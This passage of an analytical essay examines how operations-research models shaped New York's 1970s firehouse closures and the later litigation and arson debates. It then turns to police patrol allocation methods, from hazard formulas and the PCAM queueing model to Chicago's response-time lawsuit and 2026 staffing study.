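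"Disbanded" is a slippery word as well. In 1972 the department disbanded the second section of Ladder 27 and used it to form Ladder 58 at the same address. A list of this kind shows one company lost and one gained, although the neighbourhood kept its truck. Wolfe's list makes the net loss look small, but about ten of the openings date from 1967 and 1968, before the cuts. (Her openings by borough also add up to 21, not 23.)

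### The models in court

The firefighters' union and some of the affected neighbourhoods sued. The complaint in *Maye v. Lindsay*, filed in the month of the first closures, alleged that the way the city provided fire protection violated the Fourteenth Amendment (Stewart, 1972). Green and Kolesar write that the strong analysis behind the closures helped defeat such suits, and a 1974 case shows how.

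On 27 November 1974 Fire Commissioner O'Hagan announced that eight companies would close at 9 a.m. on 14 December. Opponents asked a federal court to stop the closures. In *Towns v. Beame*, Judge Cannella (1974) heard evidence on 12 and 13 December and refused on the second day, a few hours after the last census figures reached his chambers.

Proof of a racially unequal effect could be enough for the plaintiffs to win, as it no longer would be after *Washington v. Davis* in 1976. Two fire officers, one of them retired, and a state assemblyman testified that minority groups made up 90–99% of the population in seven of the eight areas. Cannella doubted that more than five were minority areas, but he assumed seven for the sake of argument and required the city to show that neutral criteria had produced the pattern.

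The city answered with a chief's testimony, RAND's reports and an affidavit from O'Hagan. O'Hagan said the department had sorted 21 regions into seven types of fire hazard. It had used a resource allocation model, developed jointly with the institute, to find regions where response times were disproportionately low for their type. Officers had then chosen to close companies whose neighbours could cover for them. Cannella found that the choice rested solely on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data" and called the location of the closures "a fortuitous circumstance".

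It was hardly a matter of chance, because districts with many fires had many companies and therefore short drives, and the rule took companies from places with short drives. Such a rule could select poor districts where most residents were black or Puerto Rican without anyone thinking about race. In Shaw, Judge Tuttle had compared each supposed criterion with the town's streets. Cannella asked whether New York had followed its criterion, but not whether response time was a good measure of protection. He had two days, and he believed that elected officials should decide whether the cuts were wise.

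People arguing about the closures often conflate the claims that the models determined the closures, that the closures increased losses, and that they caused the wave of fires. The evidence for each claim is quite different.

### Did the models choose the closures?

The budget set the number of closures, and the models strongly influenced where they fell. Wallace and Wallace say that the resource allocation model was the sole basis for the 1972 and 1974 rounds. From 1975, the department used that model to pick the regions that would lose companies and the firehouse siting model to pick the companies. Analysts removed each candidate on paper, redrew the remaining companies' areas and calculated the new average travel time. The company whose removal left the lowest average was chosen for closure. Green and Kolesar agree that the early analyses relied on the square-root law and that the siting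 model was introduced later.

Wolfe objects that RAND's staff were not present when officials made the decisions, and that Flood cites no internal memo showing how they made them. But the commissioner himself said at the time, in an affidavit in *Towns v. Beame*, that the model played a large part in the decisions.

Flood's best evidence concerns how officials handled model results they disliked. He writes that as the cuts went deeper, the models' recommended closures began to include companies in wealthier and more politically active areas. Rae Archibald, a RAND researcher who became an assistant fire commissioner, told him that if O'Hagan disliked a result "he would make you run it again and check". Elmer Chapman, who ran the department's planning and operations research bureau, said officials could not get away with closing a firehouse down the block from a judge's home, but could skip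 down the list to a company in a poorer neighbourhood, where people "didn't have a very big voice".

Chapman and Archibald were close to the decisions and had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed them. Wolfe dismisses most of Flood's witnesses as union officials and firefighters who were junior at the time, but neither description fits these two. Still, they were recalling events from more than thirty years earlier. Neither said how many closures were skipped, and Chapman gave no dates. If officials were already skipping closures in December 1974, Cannella's finding that they had relied solely on neutral data was wrong. Influence also helped companies reopen later. According to Wallace and Wallace, the only companies that reopened came from the rounds after 1974, and most were in racially integrated areas that seemed likely to gentrify.

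Flood also charges that one of the models assumed companies were always free to respond from their firehouses, which was rarely true in the Bronx. This fairly describes the siting model, and the assumption is a serious fault in busy districts. But the resource allocation model, like Rider's parametric model, subtracts busy companies before it estimates response times. The Wallaces, the institute's harshest critics, include that subtraction when they describe the formula. The siting model dates from 1975, so its assumption cannot explain the closures of 1972 and 1974.

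A better objection to the earlier model concerns its inputs. Wallace and Wallace say that the RAND team assumed two engines would go to each alarm when the standard was still three. Suppose a region has 12 engines, and six are busy on average when three go to each alarm. An analyst who assumes two will count only four as busy and predict distances about 13% too short. The error is largest where alarms are most frequent, so it makes the busiest districts look better served than they are. The actual error was probably smaller, because dispatchers in those districts often had fewer than three engines to send.

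### The Wallaces' criticisms and RAND's reply

Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, whom Thomson describes as Columbia University scholars, obtained RAND's fire reports in 1973 and have campaigned against the closures ever since. In a passage that Thomson quotes, they argued that RAND had designed fire protection around calculated travel times instead of recorded deaths, injuries, damage and workloads, and had checked its models only against another model, a simulation. They also argued that the cuts had severely weakened almost every measured aspect of firefighting, and that this decline had apparently set off an epidemic of fires that spread from one neighbourhood to the next.

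The critics had a strong case on travel time. In an undated memo from 1972 or 1973, Edward Ignall of the RAND team asked what a minute of response time was worth. He proposed comparing property damage with response distance in the 1968–69 fire records, then testing the result on the 1970–71 records. He also listed the obstacles: nobody recorded how far a fire had spread when the first crew arrived, some fires grew faster than others, and some were discovered late. The passages the Wallaces quote support the conclusion that the team knew it had not measured how response time affected losses while the city was already acting on response times. The Wallaces treat the memo as proof that the team knew its work was unethical, which is a stronger claim than those passages support.

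The Wallaces also objected to how RAND measured response time. By their account, RAND counted from the closing of the firehouse door to the crew's arrival at the alarm box. Another two to ten minutes could pass before water reached the fire, and this delay was longer in crowded tenements than in one-family houses. If two districts had equal travel times, the poorer one would therefore usually wait longer for water.

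The Wallaces were partly right about validation. Green and Kolesar confirm that the team used its simulation to test both new tactics and general theories. But the travel-time formula was based on real runs, and the Wallaces' complaint about it concerns which runs were timed. According to Wallace and Wallace, 11 of the 15 units that carried stopwatches were in Lower Manhattan, the other four were in Brooklyn and Queens, and none were in the Bronx. Thirteen were ladder trucks, two were chiefs' cars and none were engines. That is a poor sample for deciding which engines the Bronx could spare. Still, researchers confirmed the formula in other cities, and Wolfe says that GPS data have recently confirmed it too.

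The Wallaces also doubted the hazard classes. East Flatbush in Brooklyn and Astoria in Queens shared a class with Riverdale in the Bronx, although their housing and population densities differed. Because the model compared regions only within a class, a badly drawn class could make a district look overserved. The Wallaces were right that the regions were so large that an average could hide a cluster of dangerous blocks. They go too far when they object to averages as such because about half of all areas will be worse than average, since that would be true of any allocation.

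It was difficult to get the profession to judge these criticisms. The federal housing department, HUD, had paid for some of the models and was distributing them to other cities. In 1976 a HUD official told the Wallaces that they should challenge the models' scientific quality among "technical and scientific peers". They did so in 1980 in the journal *Management Science*. Their *Communications—Rand-HUD Fire Models* responded to a 1978 paper by Jan Chaiken, a RAND researcher, on how agencies had adopted the models. The Wallaces argued that publishing such a paper so late raised serious questions of professional responsibility and competence for the RAND team and the whole field.

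Chaiken, Ignall, Kolesar and Walker replied in the same issue with *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*. They objected that the Wallaces were using Chaiken's paper, which barely mentioned New York, to repeat allegations they had made for more than three years. The objection was fair as a point about the paper, but it did not defend the closures. The reply also seems to have addressed evidence, since Wolfe cites a page of it when she notes that the Wallaces had projected 340 civilian fire deaths for 1976 and that 289 people died.

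### Did the closures increase losses?

That missed forecast is evidence against the Wallaces' projections, but 289 deaths was still 18% more than the year before. Wolfe's rebuttal includes figures from the department's annual reports that allow a rough test over a longer period. The table's total for 1970 is the sum of that year's fires in homes, businesses, public spaces and vacant buildings.

| Year | Building fires, whole city | In vacant or partly vacant buildings | Building fires, Bronx | Civilian fire deaths, whole city |
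|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 47,746 | 7,024 | not given | 310 |
| 1975 | 54,957 | 11,292 | 13,738 | 245 |
| 1976 | 56,810 | 12,959 | 13,996 | 289 |
| 1977 | 50,941 | 9,750 | 12,120 | not given |
| 1978 | 44,670 | 6,194 | 10,054 | not given |

Building fires rose by about 19% between 1970 and 1976. Fires in vacant buildings account for roughly two-thirds of the increase, though the vacant-building category is probably broader in the later data. Deaths peaked in 1970, two years before the first closure. Wolfe also cites a study that found 5.4 deaths for every 1,000 building fires in 1972–78, down from 6.1 in 1958–71.

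This counts against the claim that the closures made each fire much deadlier. But a growing number of fires in empty buildings, where few people die, would lower the ratio even if occupied buildings were becoming more dangerous. With vacant buildings left out, deaths per 1,000 fires still fell from about 7.6 in 1970 to 6.6 in 1976, although 1970 was an unusually bad year. A more basic problem is that the ratio does not show whether there were more fires. If slow responses let fires ruin buildings that then stood empty and burned again, total losses would rise while deaths per fire stayed flat. The Wallaces were mainly concerned with the loss of homes, for which deaths are a weak proxy.

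Flood writes that response times rose sharply after the closures and that neighbouring companies fought up to four times as many fires. He also says that the city's fire death rate more than doubled while the national rate fell by 40%. Wolfe's crude calculation gives a rise of 61% over O'Hagan's 14 years in charge, from 23 deaths per million residents to 37. Most of those years came before the crisis, so neither figure isolates the effect of the closures. She adds that alarms were rising everywhere, so a company could get busier even if none nearby had closed.

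Other cuts make the effect of the closures even harder to isolate. Wolfe reports that the department's workforce shrank by 19% during the fiscal crisis while the number of companies fell by only 7%, so most of the staff reduction came from smaller crews and other savings rather than from the closures that the models helped to choose. Flood himself says that the city cut fire inspections by 70%, and one Brooklyn firefighter told him that a quarter to a third of hydrants did not work. Small crews and broken hydrants may together do more harm than a one-minute delay in an engine's arrival.

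The closures probably increased losses, because each one lengthened somebody's wait and the neighbouring companies in these districts were often out already. None of these figures can establish the size of the increase. A convincing estimate would compare blocks that lost a company with similar blocks that kept theirs, before and after each round of closures. Wolfe rightly complains that Flood offers no such comparison, but her own citywide totals cannot replace it.

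### What caused the wave of fires?

The closures cannot have started the fire epidemic, because alarms in New York had already risen from 69,000 in 1956 to 240,000 in 1969, and the Wallaces date the contagious spread of building fires to 1968, when the city was adding companies. Yet they have long argued that the cuts triggered the epidemic, and they repeat the claim in *Medical Emergencies and Large Fires*, which has data up to 2020. Flood, more carefully, writes that poverty, family dysfunction and old, overcrowded housing were already pushing fire rates up, and that the closings "helped turn the fire problem into a scourge".

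The Wallaces' mechanism is more plausible as an explanation of how the fires spread than of how they began. A fire that crews reach late destroys more flats. The tenants leave, the landlord stops maintaining what remains, and the next fire starts in the empty rooms. Displaced families crowd into nearby buildings, which raises the risk there. Abandonment can also spread without fire. A study of Philadelphia that the Wallaces cite found that scattered groups of abandoned houses grew over time and that the houses rarely returned to the market. A modest loss of fire protection could therefore do lasting damage in such a district, though it might do very little in a stable one.

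In *Escaping the Catastrophic Logic of Separation*, the psychiatrist Mindy Fullilove (2023) defends the Wallaces against the editors of a health journal, who wrote in 1991 that "many may not accept" the Wallaces' theory. She objects that the editors treated peer-reviewed findings as mere belief. Her complaint about tone is fair, but evidence that losing housing damaged people's health does not show how much housing was lost because firehouses closed.

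Landlord arson is the main rival explanation. The historian Bench Ansfield argues in *Born in Flames* (2025) that landlords burned their buildings for insurance money. After the urban uprisings of the 1960s, insurers threatened to leave inner cities. Congress responded in 1968 with FAIR plans, which pooled insurers' risks in return for wider coverage. Dissent's review of the book, *The Bronx Still Burns*, explains that the plans let landlords insure buildings for more than they were worth. The New Republic's review, *Who Burned the Bronx?*, describes a landlord who bought a building on Belmont Avenue in the Bronx for $5,000 and insured it for $250,000. In 1976 he hired a handyman to burn it with 17 families inside, but the handyman botched the job.

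More than one party was to blame for the fires. The Village Voice's *Arson for Hire* traced fires in 250 heavily insured buildings over five years to one interlocking network of landlords. The New Republic cites a study published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, which suggests that FAIR plans led to 13,000 extra fires in New York state in one year.

Flood thinks arson was a minor cause, responsible for no more than 1.1% of fires until 1975 and less than 7% even at its peak in the late 1970s. Ansfield's figure for 1976, quoted in Metropolitics' *The Burning of the Bronx*, is 13,752 verified arsons in buildings. That is about 24% of the year's building fires. Wolfe asks which fires Flood's 7% is a share of, because rubbish and car fires greatly outnumber building fires, and including them makes arson look rare.

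The number of arsons is uncertain too. Francis Cruthers, a fire chief, said in 1977 that marshals had confirmed between 3,600 and 4,600 arsons a year since 1972. But they did not investigate every suspicious fire, and he estimated that full investigation would show that 25–40% of building fires were deliberate. Ansfield's total is close to the bottom of that range, though it is hard to see how the city could have "verified" three times as many arsons as its marshals confirmed. Ansfield warns that arson "often erases its own archive", and the city made it even harder to confirm by cutting its fire marshals to 35 in the 1975 crisis. A department with so few investigators will confirm few arsons even if there are many, so Flood's low percentages are weak evidence that arson was rare.

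Even by Cruthers's upper estimate, most building fires were accidental or unexplained. But arson may have caused a larger share of the destruction than of the fires. Ansfield told Temple University that landlords set the most destructive fires, which is plausible, since someone who wants an insurance payout needs more than minor damage.

Evidence about which buildings burned helps to distinguish between the explanations. Metropolitics reports that public housing went largely untouched by fire, even in the Bronx, as did thousands of flats that the city took over from landlords who owed taxes. Firehouse closures would have left these buildings exposed too, but no landlord could collect insurance by burning them. Public housing is an imperfect comparison, because brick and concrete towers burn less readily than old tenements. The buildings taken for taxes are a better comparison, but the city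 acquired many of them only in the late 1970s, when fires were already falling.

The timing of the decline in fires also supports Ansfield's account. Building fires in the Bronx fell by 28% between 1976 and 1978, although none of the companies lost in 1972 and 1974 had returned. According to Dissent, arson fell after 1977 as tenants' groups pressed the city to investigate and prosecute, the state let local governments recover unpaid taxes from insurance payouts, and insurers began to vet buildings properly. But by then there were also fewer buildings left to burn, as the Bronx lost about 100,000 homes, a fifth of its stock, between 1970 and 1981. Its population fell by nearly 303,000 in the 1970s.

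The most likely account combines these causes. Poverty, ageing buildings and abandonment made fires frequent before the city closed any fire companies. Insurance then gave landlords a reason to set more, and the service cuts made fires of every kind harder to contain. The evidence that arson was a major cause is stronger than the evidence that the closures were, and Flood's claim that "the bureaucrats" burned the Bronx goes far beyond his evidence. Some of his statistics also need care. He writes that 836 "buildings" vanished from one census tract, but Wolfe shows that these were apparently housing units and that the tract had gained units by 1980. The wider devastation was still real, and by Wolfe's own count 38 Bronx tracts lost at least half their housing.

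The Wallaces also make a claim about intent, connecting the cuts to "planned shrinkage", a policy of withdrawing services from declining neighbourhoods that the city housing administrator Roger Starr proposed openly in 1976. Most of the closures had happened by then. The Wallaces accept that Starr's ideas were not official policy before that year, but they think the earlier cuts followed the same logic. Their evidence about attitudes is stronger. A RAND document sent to Daniel Patrick Moynihan, an adviser to President Nixon, treated fires in vacant buildings, abandoned cars and rubbish as deliberate "nuisance incidents". An analyst who sees a district's alarms mainly as mischief will find it easier to send fewer engines there, even without intending to harm the district.

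### The closures of 2003 and the list of 2011

The pattern of cutting companies in busy districts continued after the institute shut down. Mayor Michael Bloomberg closed six companies in 2003, and in May 2011 the department published a list of 20 more that it planned to close. Thomson mapped all 26 against fire and medical calls and found that 21 were in or immediately next to the areas with the most calls.

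The department had ranked companies by three measures: average response times for the first and second companies to arrive, the number of fires in occupied buildings that each company worked at, and its total runs. Thomson criticizes the second measure for giving food burning on a stove the same weight as a serious fire. Response time is the main problem, because it depends partly on the company that the planner is considering closing. A short response time shows that the area has had good cover, but doesn't show that it could do without that company. Using this measure repeated the cycle of the 1970s, because the companies that the city had put in the busiest areas to meet past demand now made those areas look overserved.

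Thomson mapped the closures in two ways, using the same records of some 21,000 serious fires between 2002 and 2010. About 79% of the serious fires between 2007 and 2010 were in wood-frame or other buildings without fire-resistant construction. The map of response times showed most of the cuts in the best-served council districts, where they appeared harmless. When Thomson mapped fires, casualties and medical calls instead, the cuts were in the areas that most needed help. The department released figures that supported only the first view, and Thomson thinks this is why the cuts faced little opposition.

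Thomson gives no baseline for judging the figure of 21 out of 26. Busy areas have more companies, so closing companies at random would also place many closures in them, and "immediately next to" covers much of a dense city. Census tracts with ten or more serious fires averaged 3.4 times as many fires as the others, but they also had nearly twice as many residents, so the rate per person was about 1.9 times as high, which is still a large difference in need. The study does not measure how losses changed after the six closures of 2003, and the other 20 closures were only proposed.

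The department reported an average citywide response time of 4 minutes 3 seconds to building fires, but Thomson shows that this average was a poor measure of how often responses were slow. Under a national guideline, an engine should arrive within four minutes' travel at 90% of incidents, and Thomson found that responses to about 46% of serious fires took longer than four minutes. The comparison may be somewhat harsh on the department, because the guideline covers only travel time, while a response time can include the crew's preparation. However, according to Flood, the department's figure left out the time a caller spent talking to the 911 operator, which made responses look faster. The firefighters' union put that time at more than a minute.

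Thomson wants the department to reverse its priorities and protect companies first where incidents happen, and only then where response times are long. This would break the cycle, but under a strict version of the rule, a quiet district could lose its only firehouse, already a distant one, before a busy district lost one of its five, even if the busy district's residents would barely notice the difference. A better test for each proposed closure is how much longer people would wait, how many serious fires they have, and how badly a delay would hurt them in the buildings where they live. Ignall had wanted to measure this last factor, the value of a minute, before most of the closures of the 1970s took place.

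## Dividing police patrols: from weighted formulas to queueing models

Police chiefs had been dividing officers by formula for decades when New York's analysts began work on fire companies. The police planner O. W. Wilson devised perhaps the best-known version, a hazard formula, in the late 1930s. Chaiken (1975), in *Patrol Allocation Methodology for Police Departments*, explains how the method works. Commanders list the factors that seem to call for police, such as violent crimes, other calls, arrests, street miles, or even the number of doors and windows to check. They give each factor a weight for its importance. An analyst then finds each precinct's share of the city's total for every factor and takes the weighted average:

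$$\text{share of officers}_i = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, s_{ik}}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of factor *k*, and $s_{ik}$ is the fraction of that factor found in precinct *i*. A precinct that scores 7% gets 7% of the officers.

The weighted formulas were popular because a clerk could do the arithmetic by hand and a commander could defend the result by pointing to a list of factors that seemed complete. Richard Larson, an engineer at MIT, criticized them in his 1972 book *Urban Police Patrol Analysis*. According to Green and Kolesar, he found that the formulas did not work the way police commanders thought. Chaiken's main explanation is that officers still have to deal with an activity even if a commander gives it a low weight or none, and they cannot answer other calls while they do.

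### Twenty cars and two precincts

Suppose a city has 20 patrol cars for two precincts, and each call occupies one car for 45 minutes. Precinct A gets 12 calls an hour and has 40% of the street miles, while Precinct B gets three calls and has 60% of the miles. The commanders decide that calls and street miles matter equally. A has 80% of the calls and 40% of the miles, which average 60%, so it gets 12 cars and B gets eight.

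A's twelve calls an hour, at 45 minutes each, require nine car-hours of work, so its cars are busy 75% of the time. B's calls require 2.25 car-hours each hour, so its cars are busy 28% of the time. The weights do not show this gap. A call ties up a car for 45 minutes and a street mile does not, so counting them equally is less even-handed than it sounds.

A would probably be worse off in practice. Chaiken reports that patrol cars typically spent 45–65% of their time on work other than calls, such as processing arrests, vehicle repairs and special assignments. Even at 30%, A's 12 cars would have 8.4 car-hours for nine car-hours of calls. The backlog would grow until officers skipped their other duties or dispatchers dropped calls. B's cars would still have more than twice the time they needed.

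Changing the weights can backfire. In Chaiken's example, the largest of three precincts has 54% of the city's violent outdoor crimes, 54% of its other serious crimes and 68% of the remaining calls. With equal weights, it gets 58.7% of the officers. Suppose the commanders prioritize violence by setting the weights at seven for violent crimes, two for other serious crimes and one for everything else. The precinct's share then falls to 55.2%. It has most of the city's violent crime but an even larger share of the routine calls, so shifting weight from routine calls to violence moves officers away. Those who stay spend more of their time on minor incidents. Meanwhile, the precinct with the fewest violent crimes goes from 13% of the officers to 15%.

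Police departments around the country had spent many hours trying to agree on the right weights for hazard formulas. Chaiken concluded that no right weights existed and that nobody should use a hazard formula for any purpose.

He was less critical of workload formulas, in which each weight is the number of officer-hours an activity takes. In the two-precinct city, a workload formula based on calls would give A 16 cars and B four, with each car busy 56% of the time. But many departments also counted arrests and reported crimes, which depend partly on how many officers a precinct already has. More officers make more arrests, which then appear to justify the number of officers. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's allocations shape the data it later uses. The formula also creates a bad incentive, because a commander who reduces crime loses officers at the next calculation.

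### Calls as a queue

Equal workloads do not produce equal waits, because calls arrive at random. If two calls an hour came exactly on the hour and the half-hour, and each took 30 minutes, one car could answer them all immediately. Chaiken calculated that when the same calls come at random, even with two cars, both are busy a third of the time, callers wait ten minutes on average before a car sets out, and 17% wait more than 20 minutes.

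The New York City-Rand Institute built this randomness into its Patrol Car Allocation Model, or PCAM. The program treats the calls in each precinct as a queue served by several interchangeable cars. Suppose that *n* cars are on duty, that *a* of them are busy on average, and that jobs last *s* minutes on average. Standard queueing theory gives the probability *P* that a caller has to wait for a free car, and the average wait *W* over all callers:

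$$P = \frac{\dfrac{a^n}{n!}\,\dfrac{n}{n-a}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} + \frac{a^n}{n!}\,\frac{n}{n-a}}, \qquad W = \frac{P\,s}{n-a}$$

The average number of free cars is *n* − *a*. As it approaches zero, waits grow without limit, so adding or removing a few cars changes waits far more in a precinct with few free cars than in one with many. The formula assumes that calls arrive at random at a steady rate and that job lengths vary widely around their average.

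PCAM also sorts calls by priority. When a car comes free, the dispatcher sends it to the most urgent call waiting, but officers finish any job they have started. If A has 12 cars and a third of its calls are urgent, urgent callers wait 1.3 minutes on average and the others wait 5.3. The average over all callers is 4.0 minutes, the same as it would be without priorities. A department that published only its urgent response times could therefore make a precinct that is short of cars look well served.

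The user supplies call rates, job lengths, the precinct's area and street miles, driving speeds, crime rates and an estimate of time spent on other work. PCAM then estimates:

- the average number of free cars
- how often a patrol car passes a given point
- the average travel time, using the square-root law from the fire project
- the share of calls that have to wait for a car
- the average wait at each priority level
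- the average total response time

Chaiken measured response time from when the caller reached the police to when a car arrived. Crime reduction is not on the list because, as he admitted, nobody could predict how doubling a city's patrol cars would affect crime rates. Like the fire analysts, he used proxies he could calculate.

In *A Patrol Car Allocation Model* (1978), Chaiken and his colleague Dormont describe two ways to get a recommendation from the program. In the first, a department sets performance standards, and the program finds the fewest cars that meet them on each shift in each precinct. In the second, the department fixes the total number of car-hours and chooses what to minimize, such as the average wait or the share of calls that have to wait.

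### Who waits under each objective

A typical standard in the 1970s was that no more than 10% of calls should have to wait for a free car. In the imaginary city, precinct A needs 14 cars to meet this standard and precinct B needs five. Nineteen cars are therefore enough, yet the hazard formula's division of 20 cars left 27% of A's callers waiting. The table applies the queueing formula to four ways of dividing the 20 cars, assuming that the cars only answer calls.

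| Cars (A / B) | Time busy (A / B) | Callers who wait (A / B) | Average wait in minutes (A / B) | Average wait, all callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 / 8 | 75% / 28% | 27% / 0.2% | 4.0 / 0.0 | 3.2 min |
| 14 / 6 | 64% / 38% | 8.9% / 3.0% | 0.8 / 0.4 | 0.7 min |
| 15 / 5 | 60% / 45% | 4.8% / 9.1% | 0.4 / 1.5 | 0.6 min |
| 16 / 4 | 56% / 56% | 2.5% / 24% | 0.2 / 6.2 | 1.4 min |

Assigning 15 cars to A and five to B gives the lowest average wait and the smallest share of callers who wait. A planner who wanted the best possible service for the worse-served precinct would choose 14 and six. Equalizing workload requires 16 and four, which shifts the delays from A to B, where nearly a quarter of callers now wait. Officers in both precincts are equally busy, but four overlapping calls are enough to occupy every car in B, while A has 16 cars to handle a surge. When a department assumes that equal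 workloads mean equal service for callers, the smaller precinct gets worse service.

If one car breaks down, the two efficiency objectives also lead to different splits. With 19 cars, putting 14 in A and five in B minimizes the average wait, but putting 15 in A and four in B minimizes the share of callers who wait. The second split reduces that share from 9.0% to 8.7% but raises B's average wait from 1.5 minutes to 6.2. A count of delayed calls gives a ten-second wait the same weight as a half-hour one, so minimizing it can impose long waits on a few people to spare slightly more people any wait.

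Even the hazard formula's split may be defensible. If the city wants patrol cars to pass every street equally often, it needs to equalize free cars per street mile, which takes 12 or 13 cars in A. A chief who believed that visible patrols deter crime might choose this, but would have to justify the resulting waits in A.

In *Illustrative Police Sector Redesign in District 4 in Boston*, Larson (1974) describes a similar conflict in designing patrol sectors. Sectors of equal area have similar travel times, but officers in the sparsely populated ones have less to do. Equalizing the workloads requires making those sectors larger, which lengthens travel times. He thought the word "optimize" had little meaning in a service with so many aims, so his model only calculated the consequences of whatever sectors a planner proposed.

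In *A Methodology for the Allocation of Police Patrol Vehicles*, Saladin and Vitt (1980) combined PCAM's performance measures in a single objective, with a weight for each, for Columbus, Ohio. They then ran the program several times with a different measure dominant each time. This brought back subjective weights, but they now applied to results such as waiting time instead of inputs such as street miles. That is an improvement because a commander can see how changing the weights would affect callers.

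### New York's cuts and the missing second car

New York's police began using a forerunner of PCAM in 1974. According to Green and Kolesar, PCAM was critical in deciding where to cut patrols during the financial crisis of the 1970s. RAND eventually distributed it to more than 40 US police departments, and it also reached Israel's national police and cities in Canada and the Netherlands. Most users checked at least part of the model against local data and changed their operations based on its results.

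The cuts exposed a serious fault in PCAM, which represented each call as needing one car, although several cars responded to about 30% of New York's calls. Analysts compensated by raising the call rate, counting a call that needed two cars as two separate calls. This is fairly accurate when cars are plentiful, but after the city shrank its patrol force, the department found that delays were much longer than the model predicted.

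The effect of second cars on waiting times is easy to underestimate. With 14 cars in precinct A, the average wait is 0.8 minutes if every call takes one car. If 30% of calls take two, the usual correction raises the estimated average to about 8 minutes. That estimate still leaves out the time a caller may wait for a second car after the first is assigned. Linda Green developed a queueing model that included this delay, and RAND distributed a revised PCAM based on it to 46 departments.

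The new model also made the choice of which delay to measure more important. The mayor's budget office asked Green and Kolesar whether one-officer cars could replace two-officer cars (*The Feasibility of One-Officer Patrol in New York City*, 1984). The police department had normally measured the time from a call's arrival until the dispatcher sent the first car, but a lone officer might reach a robbery well before help did. For most of their analysis, Green and Kolesar therefore measured the time until the dispatcher had sent the *last* car the incident needed.

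They concluded that the city would need about 40% more cars, and they doubted that its dispatching system could coordinate them safely. By their later account, the mayor's office wanted to go ahead without a trial. When they refused to support the plan, the office withheld part of their fee and threatened to sue for the unpublished model, hoping to give it to an analyst who would support the plan.

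By 2004 the police department no longer used the multiple-car feature it had requested, although it still sent more than one car to 30–40% of calls. It used PCAM mainly as a first step in dividing each year's new recruits among precincts "equitably". None of the planning staff had a background in this kind of modelling.

### The Chicago lawsuit

In Chicago, residents challenged the results of police deployment without a particular formula to attack. The Central Austin Neighborhood Association, a group from the city's West Side, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Illinois sued the city in October 2011. Citizen Newspaper Group's *Chicago Police Deployment Scheme Results in Inequitable, Unfair Service For Minority Neighborhoods* reports their claim that the city's deployment of officers caused disproportionate delays in areas with larger minority populations. They sued under the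 Illinois Civil Rights Act, which covers public policies with a discriminatory effect, so they did not have to prove the discriminatory purpose that constitutional claims have required since *Washington v. Davis*.

The city argued that deployment was a "political question" outside the courts' power, and the trial court dismissed the case on that ground in October 2012. An appeals court reversed the dismissal in November 2013, according to the ACLU of Illinois' *CANA v. City of Chicago*. The reversal let the claim go forward, but the appeals court did not decide whether the city had discriminated.

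Austin Weekly News' *Austin group settles court case challenging police deployment* (2021) reports that, according to data that emerged during the case, neighbourhoods of colour often had no officer available to send to a violent crime, while white neighbourhoods had plenty even for non-emergencies. The city denied the residents' allegations, and the case ended without a ruling on them.

The parties settled in October 2021. In the ACLU of Illinois' *Release and Settlement Agreement*, the city accepted as a matter of policy that equally urgent calls should not get materially different response times in different parts of Chicago. It also agreed that people in mostly minority neighbourhoods should not wait materially longer than people in mostly white ones. It promised to consider this standard when developing a new staffing model and to explain to the plaintiffs' lawyers how the model met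 it. Only the parties can ask a judge to enforce the agreement, so other residents with the same complaint cannot use it.

The settlement requires the city to publish each district's average response time every month, measured from dispatch to arrival. These averages exclude the time callers wait for an officer to become free, although the residents' central complaint was that the police had nobody to dispatch. In the two-precinct city, they would omit the average four-minute wait in A under the hazard formula. The city must also record when each call came in and whether the district had a free officer, and it agreed to post individual call records, so a skilled analyst might be able to reconstruct the full wait. But a resident who looked only at the averages could easily conclude that a district with long queues and short drives was well served.

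The arrival times were also incomplete. In 2018 the city recorded them for only 61% of calls, and it promised to do its best to reach 80% within three years. If officers in overstretched districts are more likely to forget to report their arrival, even accurate averages of the recorded times will be misleading.

### Chicago's 40% target

The police department had already asked the University of Chicago Crime Lab for help with a staffing model, and the lab began its *Workforce Allocation Analysis* in 2019. The department wanted officers to spend no more than 60% of their time answering calls. The lab's *Workforce Allocation Summary* (2023) calls this ratio "a policy decision, not a research question".

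The Crime Lab's program ranked patrol cars by the share of time they spent on calls. It added a car to help the busiest one, assumed that the two would split the work evenly, and repeated this until no car was busy more than 60% of the time. The researchers acknowledged that both cars might go to the same call, and that faster service might lead residents who had given up calling to start again. The city never implemented the model.

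A new study by Matrix Consulting Group uses the same ratio. The department hired the firm to do an independent analysis of police staffing, which a 2023 city ordinance required. For patrol, Matrix set a target of 40% "proactive time", the share of an officer's shift not spent on calls. The Chicago Police Department's *Workforce Allocation Study*, a summary of the draft, explains that this is an average over all hours and is closer to 30% at busy times of day. Using dispatch records from 2024, Matrix found that staffing was fairly even across districts but workload was not, which made response times inconsistent. Service was therefore still uneven after the settlement, though workload figures cannot show whether Black and Latino residents still wait longer than white ones.

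The department published the full 767-page report on 1 April 2026, and some of the rankings surprised people. Second City Cop's *Overstaffed?* (2026), a post on an anonymous police blog, quotes press reports that put proactive time at 40.1% on average citywide, 63% in the Lincoln district on the North Side, and 56% in Englewood, which had 141 shooting victims in 2025. Moving officers until every district had 40% would remove 50 of Lincoln's 135 officers and 53 from Englewood.

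These findings, which the blog calls ridiculous, follow directly from the objective. Proactive time measures how far officers' hours exceed the time they spend on calls, and it reflects violence only through the time those calls take. If a city sends extra officers to a district because of shootings, officers there will have more free time, and the district will look overstaffed. New York's busy fire districts looked overprotected for the same reason. If free time is meant partly to prevent violence, Englewood may need more of it than Lincoln, but a single target for all districts doesn't allow for that.

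Matrix estimated that the city would need 270 more patrol officers to reach 40% in every district without taking officers from any of them. Since the citywide average is already 40.1%, the existing officers would be about enough if the department could move them freely. Nearly all of the 270 are therefore needed because no district may lose officers. This rule protects Englewood and may be the only politically realistic option, but it also protects Lincoln's much larger surplus. Residents of the short-staffed districts have to wait until the city can recruit and pay the new officers. Matrix also proposed periodic rebalancing by workload, which could eventually reduce Lincoln's surplus.

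The ordinance required the Chicago Police Department to release a complete copy of the report. But the news site Inside Chicago Government reports in *Some police workforce allocation recommendations kept secret* (2026) that the department blacked out all or part of 70 pages. Most of the redactions concerned gang, narcotics and intelligence units, and some hid staffing numbers that were already public. The department has said that the recommendations are not mandates and depend on staffing levels, labour agreements and the budget.

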